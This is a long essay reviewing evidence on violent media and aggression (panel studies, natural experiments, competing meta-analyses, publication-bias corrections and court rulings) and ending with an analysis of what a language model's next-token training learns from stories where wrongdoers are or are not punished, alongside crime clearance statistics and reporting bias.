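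However they code the games, the two sides disagree most about how to interpret the correlation between adolescents' usual levels of violent play and aggression. Teng and Bushman argue that many of the adolescents had already played violent games for years by the age of 11, so any harm would already be part of their usual level of aggression and would appear as a difference between people. This is possible, and it is a real limit of the within-person method, which treats everything that happened before the first survey as part of someone's character. But temperament could also produce the correlation of .24 between people, even if the games had no effect. The correlation can't count as evidence of accumulated harm until a study separates the two explanations, which would require starting with much younger children.

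Lacko and his colleagues reply that if the harm builds up over years, its pattern should differ between older and younger adolescents, and neither team found such a difference. They also complain that the critics' theory, Anderson and Bushman's General Aggression Model, is compatible with positive, zero and negative effects alike, which would mean that no panel study can test it. The model holds that violent media trigger aggressive thoughts and feelings, and that with frequent repetition these become lasting traits. In Lacko's account, his critics suggested that the negative within-person effect fits catharsis, the idea that people work off their aggression by playing. But the model predicts the opposite, and Bushman has spent years arguing against catharsis.

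Other within-person studies also disagree. Zhaojun Teng, Bushman's co-author, had earlier surveyed Chinese adolescents three times and found that increases in violent gaming were associated with increases in aggression. Kersten and Greitemeyer questioned players in 27 sessions and found an effect of .01 in one study and no significant effect in another. In both cases, players judged how violent their own games were, and a teenager who is becoming more aggressive might judge the same game differently.

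### Towns and countries that got television

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem of temperament by studying an event that viewers didn't choose. The classic example is the arrival of television in a rural Canadian town that researchers called Notel. They compared it with Unitel, which already had the public channel CBC, and Multitel, which had CBC and American stations. Observers watched 45 children from the three towns in the playground when the children were in their first or second year of school, and again two years later. Physical and verbal aggression rose in Notel after television came but not in the other two towns.

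The Federal Trade Commission's review calls this some of the most persuasive evidence that violent media increase aggression, but it also reports two findings that complicate that conclusion. Children in Unitel were about as aggressive as children in Multitel, although they saw none of the more violent American programmes. In those two towns, how much television children watched at the start didn't predict their aggression two years later. Both findings suggest that something other than violent content may explain the change in Notel's children. Television takes time away from sport, family meals and playing outside, and any of these might affect how children behave. Because only one town got television, anything else that happened there in those two years could also have caused the change.

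Tony Charlton and his colleagues had a similar opportunity on St Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic that first received satellite television in 1995. They filmed children in school playgrounds before and after, and found no general rise in antisocial behaviour. Islanders knew one another well and watched over one another's children, which may have limited television's influence. If so, television's effect depends heavily on what happens in real life when a child hits someone.

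Brandon Centerwall compared violence in the United States and Canada with violence in South Africa, where television arrived decades later, in 1976. In the 1960s, violence rose quickly in the United States and Canada but stayed steady in South Africa, where it increased after television arrived. But 1976 was also the year of the Soweto uprising, and critics have pointed out that the comparison ignores South Africa's political and social upheaval. It also doesn't distinguish news from crime dramas.

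### Violent films and quiet evenings

The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna looked for effects within hours of viewing. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), they compared daily assaults in American police records from 1995 to 2004 with the audiences for violent films. Those audiences vary from weekend to weekend depending on what studios have released, which has little to do with how violent people feel at the time.

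Dahl and DellaVigna found that assaults fell when more people went to see violent films, although they should have risen if such films make people aggressive in the way the experiments suggest. For every extra million people who saw a violent film, assaults fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between six in the evening and midnight, and by more between midnight and six in the morning. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

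The evening fall is simple to explain, because violent films attract the young men who are most likely to start fights and keep them out of bars while they watch. The fall after midnight is more surprising, because the audience has left by then and has only recently seen the film. Dahl and DellaVigna attribute it mainly to people drinking less when they spend the evening at a film.

This doesn't contradict the laboratory experiments. Suppose a group of young men would commit ten assaults on a night of drinking. If they see a peaceful film instead, they commit three afterwards, and if they see a violent film, they commit four. The violence on screen has caused one extra assault, but crime records show only the total, which is six lower than it would have been without the film. A laboratory experiment can detect the one extra assault but not the overall drop of six, because everyone in it spends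 the same twenty minutes in the same room.

For the same reason, Dahl and DellaVigna's result can't show that violent films teach nothing. Keeping people occupied prevents assaults only while they are occupied, but something they have learned could affect their behaviour for years. The economists found no rise in assaults during the three weeks after a film, but say their method can't measure longer-term effects.

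Patrick Markey and colleagues looked for longer-term effects of video games in *Violent Video Games and Real-World Violence* (2015). Over 33 years, annual game sales were unrelated to violent crime in the same year or up to four years later. Aggravated assaults were lower in months with higher sales, and homicides tended to fall in the months after popular violent games were released. Keeping players at home would explain fewer assaults in the month of a sale, but it's less obvious why that would reduce homicides months later. Monthly totals also don't show whether the buyers were the people who might have committed the crimes.

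Ferguson and Bushman draw opposite conclusions from the fall in crime. In Scientific American's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, Ferguson asks why Americans commit so little violent crime when they play more violent games than ever. The violent crime rate fell by 49% between 1993 and 2022. Bushman answers that it would have fallen further without the games. The trend alone can't settle the matter, as with the broadcasters' similar argument about television. But the figures make it hard to believe that violent games are a major cause of crime, unless something else reduced crime by even more than it fell.

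### What audiences expect to happen to wrongdoers

Almost none of these researchers recorded whether the violence they studied was punished. Eron's team asked for favourite programmes, Lacko's used a violence score, and Dahl and DellaVigna relied on ratings of how violent each film was. A film in which every criminal is punished could get the same rating as one in which they all go free. These studies therefore can't show whether impunity matters. Lacko's team has published its data, including the names of about 1,300 games, so someone could rate how each game treats wrongdoers and rerun the analysis.

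There is a little more evidence about what audiences come to believe. In *Fictional Narratives Cultivate Just-World Beliefs* (2008), the psychologist Markus Appel asked people how much television they watched, how much of it was fiction, and how far they agreed that people generally get what they deserve. People who watched more fiction believed more strongly in a just world. People who watched more television overall tended to see the world as mean and frightening, as Gerbner had claimed.

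This finding makes more sense if viewers judge a story by how it ends than if they count unpunished scenes, because many villains who escape punishment in scene after scene lose in the end. If viewers counted scenes, those who watched the most fiction should have been the least likely to believe in justice, since most violent scenes on American television show no immediate punishment. A viewer can also see justice in a good character's happiness, even if the story never mentions the villain's fate.

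But Appel's finding is a correlation across people, and it has the same weakness as the others. Someone who already believes that life is fair may enjoy stories that fit that belief and avoid the news. Believing that people get what they deserve is also different from expecting the police to catch a thief. A viewer might think that a swindler will end up lonely and miserable without expecting him to go to court.

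The *Grand Theft Auto* experiment in Singapore came closer to testing beliefs about crime, and it avoided the problem of selection by assigning the game at random. According to Dolan, Yew Mun Gabriel Chong and colleagues found that students who played for twelve hours gave higher estimates than the other students of the share of deaths caused by car accidents and drug overdoses, both common in the game. But they gave no higher estimates of assault or serious crime, and they were less likely to believe that stealing a car is easy or happens often, although it takes seconds in the game. The researchers suggested that the contrast with Singapore, where crime is rare, had strengthened the students' existing beliefs. Since car theft was only one of five beliefs tested, the reversal may also have been due to chance.

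## Why the meta-analyses disagree

Each camp can cite dozens of studies in its favour, and each has pooled them to try to settle the argument. The averages published since 2015 lie close together, but researchers still disagree, now mostly about which studies to include, what to adjust for, and whether such a small average is meaningful.

### The averages since 1994

Haejung Paik and George Comstock published the best-known early meta-analysis in 1994. According to Big Think's *New Consensus Links Viewing Media Violence With Acting Violently*, they pooled 217 studies published between 1957 and 1990 and found that media violence had a moderate to large short-term effect on physical violence against another person.

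Bushman and Huesmann added video games, music and comic books in *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006). They predicted that brief exposure would affect adults more than children, because priming works on scripts a person already has and adults have had longer to store them. They also predicted that long-term exposure would affect children more, because children learn new scripts more easily. The average effects fitted both predictions, although studies of adults and children may differ in more than participants' age.

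In *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), Anderson's team covered only games and set stricter quality standards than earlier meta-analysts. Huesmann wrote that the result was "nailing the coffin shut" on doubts. In *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015), Ferguson pooled studies of children and adolescents and called the effects of games minimal on aggression, school performance, depression and attention.

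*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) included only studies that followed players for three months to four years. It tested whether violent gaming predicted later physical aggression among players who had been equally aggressive at the start. Drummond and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with some newer studies and a preregistered plan.

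| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Average for aggressive behaviour (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Paik and Comstock, 1994 | 217, on television and film | .38 in experiments, .19 in surveys |
| Bushman and Huesmann, 2006 | 431, on all violent media | .19 |
| Anderson's team, 2010 | 136 papers on violent games | about .20 |
| Ferguson, 2015 | 101, on games and young people | .06 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | 24 long-term studies, over 17,000 people | .11, or .08 with all covariates |
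| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | 28 long-term samples, about 21,000 people | .06 |

The top figure, .38, comes from experiments that measured aggression soon after a film, and the bottom one, .06, comes from surveys that measured it months or years after people had reported their gaming. The last two rows also contain regression coefficients, which are correlations adjusted for other variables and are usually lower than raw correlations. Given these differences, the fall from .38 to .06 does not mean that violent entertainment has become less harmful.

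Drummond and colleagues describe a downward trend, from .15 in early averages to .10, then .078, then their own .059. The step from .10 to .078 isn't evidence of a trend, because both figures come from the same 24 studies with different adjustments. The more recent studies in their own pool did find smaller effects, which is better evidence.

The two latest averages for games are compatible. The 95% confidence interval runs from .053 to .102 for Prescott and colleagues with all covariates, and from .034 to .084 for Drummond's team, so a true average of .07 would fit both. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Drummond's team took most of its studies from Prescott's list. Still, researchers are drawing opposite conclusions from nearly the same average.

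Newer work has extended the analysis to songs. In *A meta-analysis on the relationships between violent song lyrics and aggressive behavior*, Barlett and Kjærvik (2025) treated behaviour, feelings, thoughts and physical arousal as separate outcomes, which is useful because a song can make a listener angry without making him hit anyone. Anderson's side can also cite research published between 2015 and 2022, after psychologists had begun to tighten their methods. Across 123 samples and almost 108,000 people, exposure to violent media was still associated with more aggressive feelings, thoughts and behaviour.

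### Which studies to include and what to adjust for

Meta-analysts have to decide what counts as aggression before they average results. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, a comment on the 2010 meta-analysis, Ferguson and John Kilburn attacked the choices Anderson's team had made. They pointed out that several meta-analyses limited to outcomes resembling serious aggression had found little effect, and complained that the team had missed published studies with null results.

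Prescott's team addressed part of this criticism by counting only overt physical aggression. As Washington State Magazine's *the evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* explains, critics had objected to studies that measured aggressive thoughts or language instead of hitting and pushing. The average remained positive, so the link doesn't depend entirely on those measures.

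Drummond and colleagues also thought Prescott's team had overlooked several long-term studies and had entered higher figures for some studies than the original papers reported. They acknowledged that the higher figures may have come from special analyses the team requested from the original researchers, but in one case nobody can check because the data are lost.

Researchers have analysed some datasets several times and got different results, so a meta-analyst has to pick one analysis. For a large survey in Singapore, Drummond's team picked a preregistered analysis that Ferguson had co-written. The team's rule of favouring preregistered work was sensible, but Ferguson was also one of its three members. Anderson and Bushman are in the same position when their meta-analyses include their own experiments.

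Researchers must next choose covariates, the other characteristics they hold constant, such as sex and family life. When Prescott and colleagues adjusted only for earlier aggression, their estimate was .106, and when they adjusted for every available covariate, it fell to .078. If boys from violent homes choose violent games, the lower figure is more accurate. But if violent games cause some of what the covariates measure, the lower figure is too low, because the adjustment removes part of the games' effect. Critics raised this problem, called overcontrol, about the British survey of 2019.

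The choice of which variables to adjust for may matter less than both sides assume. Among the studies Drummond pooled, those that adjusted for more of the recommended variables did not report significantly smaller effects.

Ferguson's critics also objected to his averaging adjusted coefficients. One study might adjust for sex alone and another for sex, family conflict and depression, so two coefficients of .06 may measure different things. Ferguson replied that the coefficients had not distorted the 2015 average and that raw correlations can mislead too. He has a point about raw correlations, since males and females differ in both gaming and aggression.

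Drummond's team found much larger differences when it sorted the studies by how they measured things:

| Feature of the study | Average with it | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures aggression the same way as other studies | .026 | .113 |
| Uses a measure of aggression validated in clinics | −.005 | .070 |
| Takes violence ratings from someone other than the player | .028 | .079 |
| Cites at least one study that conflicts with its hypothesis | .032 | .114 |

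The team also gave each study a point for each of six good practices, including preregistration and asking both parent and child. The ten highest-scoring studies had an average effect of .012, with a confidence interval from −.010 to .034. Drummond and colleagues conclude that careless methods create most of the apparent effect. If researchers can alter their aggression questionnaire between studies, they can settle, even unintentionally, on the version that gives the result they expect.

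That is a plausible reading of the first row, but the second row can be read differently. Clinicians use instruments such as the Child Behaviour Checklist to find children with serious conduct problems. A game that made ordinary boys shove each other a little more might barely change their scores. Drummond's team answers that well-tested measures should detect real effects better than poor ones, but this is true only if they measure the kind of aggression games are supposed to cause. Only five of the 28 samples used a clinically validated measure, and these comparisons of separate practices were exploratory.

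The citation result is also hard to interpret. The team takes the higher average among one-sided papers as a sign that researchers who expect an effect tend to find one. But researchers who find no effect must explain why others did, so they naturally cite them, while those who find an effect can more easily leave out studies that disagree. The one-sided citations may therefore be a consequence of what the researchers found, rather than a sign of what they expected.

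### Correcting for experiments that nobody published

Publication bias distorts a meta-analysis most when the studies are small. Suppose violent games have a true effect of .08 and many laboratories test it on 100 students each. At that sample size, a result has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results in the expected direction, every published experiment will report an effect at least two and a half times the true one. Pooling a hundred of these experiments will produce a very precise estimate that is still far too high.

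Meta-analysts look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly on either side. If small studies with low results are missing, the plot is lopsided. In the trim-and-fill method, the analyst removes the most extreme small studies until the plot is symmetrical and finds its centre. The analyst then puts those studies back, adds an imaginary mirror image of each, and averages all the studies. Anderson's team did this and reported little bias. For the best experiments on aggressive behaviour, the method lowers the average effect only from .21 to .18.

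Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, applied several other methods to the same studies. In one, they fitted a line through the funnel plot to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. Another, the *p*-curve, plots the *p*-values of only the significant results, usually those below .05. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. When an effect is real, more of these *p*-values should fall below .01 than just under .05. For the best experiments the curve was roughly flat, which suggests either that there was no effect or that researchers had tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

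Hilgard and colleagues estimated the effect on aggressive behaviour at between .02 and .15, depending on the method, with the *p*-curve giving .08. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .21, a researcher needs about 140 participants, but detecting an effect of .08 requires about 960. Four in five of the experiments that Anderson's team had rated best had fewer than 140 participants.

Anderson's team had also reported that better experiments found larger effects. Hilgard's team found that these experiments showed more signs of bias than the rest, and that their effects were no larger after correction for bias. The quality criteria had excluded nearly all the non-significant results, so the judgements of quality may have favoured experiments that found significant effects.

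Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, conceding that selective publishing has distorted what psychologists know about violent games. But when they removed outliers, averaged the five most precise studies and modelled how often journals reject null results, most of their estimates stayed fairly close to the original. They concluded that the published average is only modestly too high.

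This reply is weak because the most precise experiments had to be accepted by the same journals as the others. Kepes and colleagues also assumed in advance the rejection rates used to model journals' behaviour, so if journals were harsher than that, the corrected figure is still too high. Hilgard's methods, however, can be badly wrong when the true effect varies between experiments. More statistical analysis of the same small experiments won't settle whether to trust Kepes and colleagues' corrections, which show a modest effect and some bias, or Hilgard's, which may show little except bias.

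Large preregistered experiments, whose plans are fixed in advance, could help settle the disagreement. Drummond and colleagues count perhaps ten or twelve preregistered studies of violent games by 2020, of various designs, and say that most found no effect.

The dispute over missing experiments largely doesn't affect the surveys. Hilgard and colleagues found that the correlations from one-off surveys looked mostly unbiased, and neither Prescott's team nor Drummond's found publication bias in the long-term studies. Both camps can therefore accept that people who play violent games more are, on average, somewhat more aggressive, although the surveys don't establish whether the games made them so.

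### How large a correlation of .06 is

Squaring .06 gives .0036, so the two measures share 0.36% of their variance. Most people find that figure hard to picture, and psychologists often use a two-by-two table instead. For example, 200 people could be divided into the 100 who play violent games more and the 100 who play them less, and then into a more and a less aggressive half. If gaming and aggression were unrelated, 50 of the 100 who play more would fall in the more aggressive half. With a correlation of *r*, the expected percentage in that half is 50 + 50*r* for those who play more and 50 − 50*r* for those who play less.

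| Correlation | Shared variance | Heavier players in the more aggressive half | Lighter players in the more aggressive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| .06 | 0.36% | 53 in 100 | 47 in 100 |
| .10 | 1% | 55 in 100 | 45 in 100 |
| .20 | 4% | 60 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| .38 | 14% | 69 in 100 | 31 in 100 |

A correlation of .06 can be described as a difference of 53 to 47 or as 0.36% of variance, and the first sounds much larger. The percentage of variance can make useful effects look negligible, as with aspirin and heart attacks. The 53-to-47 comparison can exaggerate small effects because it treats people as simply high or low on each measure. If gaming and aggression both vary continuously along bell curves, splitting people at the middle of each gives about 52 to 48 for a correlation of .06 and 56 to 44 for .20.

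### Whether so small an effect matters

The case for taking small effects seriously is strongest for rare and serious behaviour. Suppose that half of a population plays violent games, that aggression follows a bell curve, and that the games make every player slightly more aggressive, enough to produce a correlation of .06. About 116 of every 10,000 players would then be among the most aggressive 1% of the population, compared with 84 of every 10,000 non-players. The typical player would hardly change, but players would be 38% more likely than non-players to be in that group. In a country with millions of players, that difference would amount to a lot of people.

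The calculation depends on the games affecting everyone equally. They might instead make many teenagers slightly ruder without changing the few dangerous ones. Ferguson adds that researchers who predict harm across a whole population should accept population data, such as the fall in violent crime, as a test of that prediction.

Small effects could also build up within one person. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer have argued that even a correlation of .05 can matter in the long run if the same influence acts on someone repeatedly. Drummond and colleagues looked for this by comparing studies that followed people for different lengths of time, and found slightly smaller effects in the longer studies.

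Their claim that this directly contradicts the idea of accumulation is too strong. The relation between study length and effect was −.046, less than half the size they require before taking any other effect seriously, and elsewhere they sensibly read it as almost no relation. A long gap between surveys also isn't the same as long exposure. A boy who plays shooters at 12 may have given them up by 13, and then his aggression at 16 is little evidence of what four years of shooters would have done. Still, if effects accumulated strongly, the longer studies should show some sign of it, and they don't.

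The main argument against taking small effects seriously is that they may not be real. Drummond and colleagues found an average effect whose whole confidence interval falls below .10, the threshold they had set in advance. They defend this threshold partly by noting that earlier researchers had predicted effects of .20 to .30.

Calling an effect of .06 too small mixes two objections. The effect might be too small to matter even if it is real, or too small to distinguish from the errors of loose methods. Drummond's team says it worries more about the second. It cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who observed that nearly everything in human affairs correlates slightly with everything else, which he called the "crud factor". In a large enough sample, these tiny correlations all become statistically significant. Other researchers found that eating potatoes and wearing glasses were as closely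 related to teenagers' well-being as screen time was.

Ferguson and John Wang found something similar in the Singapore survey. Violent games predicted later aggression no better than variables with no obvious connection to it, and the best predictor they tried was the age at which a child moved to a new city.

This is the sceptics' most persuasive argument, because it compares the effect of games with a measured background instead of a conventional threshold. It doesn't prove that games have no effect, since a real effect of .06 would look the same as an artefact of .06. But someone who wants to restrict games because of that figure needs a reason to think this correlation is different from the others.

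Scientific American reported the same dispute when Prescott's team published its results. Ferguson called an effect of .08 essentially meaningless and suggested that flaws in the studies might account for it. Jay Hull, one of Prescott's co-authors, disagreed about what the effect meant, but neither man disputed the figure.

### Where the camps agree

The statisticians Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele tried in 2019 to show that the rival meta-analyses conflict less than their authors think. They suspected that researchers had paid too much attention to averages, so they estimated what share of the true effects exceeds a given size. True effects probably vary, because a gory shooter may affect a hot-tempered boy differently than a cartoon brawl affects a calm one. The results of Drummond's studies differed far more than chance would explain.

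After applying their own correction for publication bias, they got an average effect of .14 for the studies in Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis. They estimated that practically all the true effects were above zero, 76% were above .10, and only 10% were above .20. So even the data most favourable to Anderson's side suggest that the effects are nearly always positive but seldom as large as the average his team published.

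Ferguson objected that the figure of 100% must be wrong because some of the studies reported effects below zero. This confuses a study's result with the true effect behind it. If the true effect is .05, a small study will quite often get a negative result by chance. A better objection is that Mathur and VanderWeele took the original studies at face value, as they acknowledge. If loose methods slightly inflate every result, nearly all the estimates will be positive even if games have no effect.

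In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content*, Drummond and Sauer accept that the meta-analyses can agree, but on a smaller effect. They argue that Hilgard's corrected estimates come close to the .06 that Ferguson found. They compare these figures with the average effects in experiments on extrasensory perception, which are statistically significant and about as large.

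Mathur thought the comparison with mind-reading research unfair, because it is far more plausible that violent games affect aggression than that people can read minds. That is reason enough not to dismiss both bodies of research together. But if nobody can read minds, the comparison still shows that ordinary psychological methods can produce an average effect of this size when there is no real effect.

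### Punished and rewarded violence in the averages

Reviewers have long expected the influence of screen violence to depend on its consequences in the story. Sound Vision's *Television Violence and Behavior* quotes Comstock and Paik, who in 1991 grouped the features that increase this influence under four headings. The first, "efficacy", covers violence that is rewarded or goes unpunished.

A meta-analyst could test whether impunity matters by sorting studies by whether the aggressor prospers or suffers, then comparing the average effects. This would treat the outcome of the violence as a moderator, a feature that may make the effect larger or smaller. Drummond and colleagues tested the players' age and ethnicity and the study's year, length, controls, methods and citations as moderators, but not whether the games rewarded or punished violence. Their average of .06 combines both kinds of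 game, so it can't show how much of the effect, if there is one, comes from impunity.

Sorting whole studies in this way would give weak evidence in any case, because films in which the attacker wins may also be bloodier, or researchers may have shown them to older children. Pooling experiments that change only the ending would be better, but researchers have run few.

### Courts and professional bodies

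The US Supreme Court weighed this research in 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The court struck down the law 7–2. Because games are protected speech, California needed to show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the studies showed at best a correlation with "minuscule real-world effects".

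Scalia also used Anderson's own evidence against the law. Anderson had testified that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of other violent media, and had found similar effects from cartoons, which California wasn't proposing to restrict. Scalia added that children have always read violent stories, and mentioned the queen in *Snow White*, who has to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies. The queen is punished for her wrongdoing, unlike many characters in games, but that difference played no part in the ruling. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed many studies on each side and thought judges should defer to the legislature on a question that experts found so hard. The majority was deciding whether the evidence could justify a limit on speech, which requires stronger evidence than a psychologist needs to call an effect likely.

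The American Psychological Association has moved in a similar direction, but not as far. In 2013, more than 200 scholars wrote to it to object to its earlier statements on violent media. Its 2015 resolution, issued with a task force's report, still repeated the link to aggression. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, a critique of that report, reports difficulty reproducing the meta-analysis behind it. Some of the included studies didn't seem to contain relevant data, and the task force had left out many others that did.

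In their own selection of studies, the critics found a negligible link between violent games and aggressive behaviour, small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and a stronger link with desensitisation, a weaker reaction to violence after seeing a lot of it. The desensitisation result deserves more attention than it usually gets because it comes from sceptics. They also thought poor methods and researchers' expectations had raised the figures, especially in experiments.

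In 2020 the association revised its resolution. It kept the claim of a small, reliable link between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, and warned more firmly against blaming games for violence. It said that attributing shootings to video games was not scientifically sound and drew attention away from better-established causes, such as a history of violence. The averages largely support this position, though critics dispute the word "reliable". Surveys reliably find a correlation between gaming and aggression, but researchers haven't shown as reliably that the games cause the aggression.

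*Grand Theft Auto III* prompted lawsuits in the early 2000s that blamed the series for real murders, but by August 2026 Scientific American found far less anxiety about the forthcoming *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Bushman told the magazine that violent games are a risk factor for aggression, though provocation is probably the most important one. He still thinks the games make players numb to violence and readier to regard aggression as "no big deal". Ferguson said a game can upset people, but the feeling soon passes because nothing real is at stake.

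## What a text predictor can learn from punished and unpunished wrongs

A language model in pretraining learns only to predict text, so we can work out in theory what it should learn from stories in which wrongdoers go unpunished.

The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what came next. Treat the end of a scene as a single prediction, and suppose that 29% of the scenes that look alike to the model contain a penalty for the wrongdoer. If the model gives a penalty the probability *q*, its average error is:

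−0.29 log *q* − 0.71 log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, the expected loss is lowest, at 0.60, when *q*, the model's probability of a penalty, is .29. A model that expected a penalty 90% of the time would have a loss of 1.67, and one that expected it 5% of the time would have a loss of 0.91. Training therefore corrects a model whether it expects penalties too often or too rarely.

When a thief in a novel drives away, the model does best by predicting that he will, even if the novelist loathes him. Predicting a theft is different from committing one, although the difference shrinks once developers let a model's output send emails or run commands.

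### One hundred invented stories

Suppose a hypothetical set of 100 stories has one wrong in each. Someone punishes the wrongdoer within the scene in 29 stories, a share taken from the television count. The punishment comes later in 38 and never in 33.

A model that has learned these stories well will predict that the scene ends without a penalty, because 71% of the scenes do, and that the wrongdoer suffers by the end of the story, because 67% of them do. Of the 71 stories where the scene ends without a penalty, 38 (54%) have the wrongdoer punished later. If those 38 punishments are spread evenly over ten further scenes, fewer than four fall in each, so the model should give punishment in the next scene a probability of about 5%.

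If this model wrote to the end of the story, the wrongdoer would be punished more often than not, but someone who asked for only one more paragraph would nearly always see him get away, and might conclude that the model had learned that wrongs go unpunished. Whether a real model learns to predict late punishments depends partly on how much text it processes at once. Developers split long documents into pieces for training, and if a crime and the arrest fall in different pieces, the model can't learn the connection between them.

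The 100 stories also hide differences between kinds of story. Suppose half of all stories belong to a detective genre that punishes 90% of wrongs and half to a gangster genre that punishes 20%. The average is 55%, but a model that recognises the genre predicts 90% in one and 20% in the other, neither more nor less. It would use the average only for a text that gave no clue to its genre:

P(punished) = 0.9 × P(detective) + 0.2 × P(gangster)

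What has already happened in the story is itself a clue. If a wrong goes unpunished, the odds are eight to one that this is a gangster story, and the model should expect punishment for the next wrong only 28% of the time. If the first wrong is punished, the figure for the next one rises to 77%. (This assumes that each genre punishes every wrong at the same rate, whatever came before.)

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed the theory behind this kind of inference in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argue that when documents stay coherent over long stretches, a model has to infer a hidden property of the whole document to predict its next words. They trained two kinds of network on a small artificial dataset of such documents, and both could then pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This shows that training on prediction alone can produce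 the skill, though the artificial data was very different from gangster novels.

Later theorists have kept the idea. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models each document as words generated by its own randomly drawn rule for what follows what. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which of the model's learned concepts apply. On this view, a user's question about burglary may lead a model to draw on what it learned from police leaflets or locksmiths' manuals, and not from thrillers. So even if we knew exactly how often wrongdoing is punished in fiction, we couldn't tell from that what a model would predict in a particular conversation.

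### What the statistics are skewed against

People who worry about unpunished wrongs in training text usually assume that stories are too lenient. Stories can be lenient compared with what wrongdoers deserve and still be harsh compared with what happens to them. Official figures give a rough idea of the second comparison:

| Offences | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, United States, 2025 | 66.5% | Cases that police cleared |
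| Reported violent crime, United States, 2025 | 47.4% | Cases that police cleared |
| Reported property crime, United States, 2025 | 17.4% | Cases that police cleared |
| Robbery, England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 10.5% | Charge or summons |
| Theft, England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 9.1% | Charge or summons |
| All offences with a victim, England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 7.3% | Charge or summons |

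The American figures for violent and property crime come from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), and the murder figure comes from the crime analyst Jeff Asher's *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*. The British figures come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), which leaves out fraud. British police closed 40.9% of these cases, and 69.4% of thefts, without identifying a suspect.

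The two countries' figures aren't comparable. American police count a case as cleared when they arrest someone, or by "exceptional means", such as when the identified offender has died. British police need a charge or summons to count a case as solved, and 6.9% of their cases were still open when the Home Office counted.

Even the American figures overstate how often offenders are punished, because not every arrest leads to a conviction and police can't clear crimes they never hear about. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, a survey of victims, people reported 73% of robberies to the police but only 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Overall, they reported almost half of violent incidents. If police cleared 47% of those, they cleared under a quarter of the total. This estimate is rough because the survey includes simple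 assaults and the FBI's figure doesn't.

By this standard, fiction may punish wrongdoing more often than real life does. A crime series that let half its thieves go free would still punish thieves far more reliably than American police do. But the television coders counted a friend's scolding or the aggressor's own regret as punishment, and police don't record those. A man who steals from his brother may be cut off by him without ever being investigated. The official figures therefore can't prove that stories punish too much, but they do show that a text full of unpunished wrongs may describe the world accurately.

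A model that predicts that most bicycle thieves will escape is correct, and a victim who asks whether the bicycle will turn up needs an answer that reflects this. Correcting the training text to include only stories in which every thief goes to prison would make the model less accurate about theft, and might not make it any more honest.

### What people leave out when they write

Text also departs from reality because writers choose what to mention. Reporting bias is the tendency to mention unusual events more often than their real frequency warrants. Earlier research cited in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found that "people murder" is a more common word pair than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes this bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give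 as much information as the listener needs and no more.

Models can inherit the bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana", and the language model RoBERTa ranked green first when researchers asked what colour most bananas are.

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models better match people's judgements of the colours of 521 objects. Counting word pairs in the books identified the most typical colour for 36% of the objects, and RoBERTa and other small models did about as well. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 65% after seeing five examples. For objects with a single usual colour, such as carrots, it reached 81%, against 44% for the counts. The researchers suggest that large models may make better use of longer passages, or of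 words such as "most", since a writer who mentions a green banana seldom adds that most bananas are green. They also warn against generalising from colours.

Kamath and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about models that handle images as well as text. People writing captions seldom mention that a cat is to the left of a dog, or how many people are standing in a field. In one collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1% described where things were in relation to one another. Models trained on such captions were poor at counting, at negation, and at judging place and time. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this, but asking annotators to write down what people normally omit helped.

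The two results fit together if a larger model is better at using information that is somewhere in its training text but can't supply information that is hardly there. Governments publish clearance rates and journalists repeat them, so a large model can learn that police solve few burglaries even if every burglar in the novels it trained on gets caught. But people rarely write about what happened after a colleague took credit for someone else's work, because usually nothing did. Stories may be most of what a model has to learn from about everyday wrongs like that.

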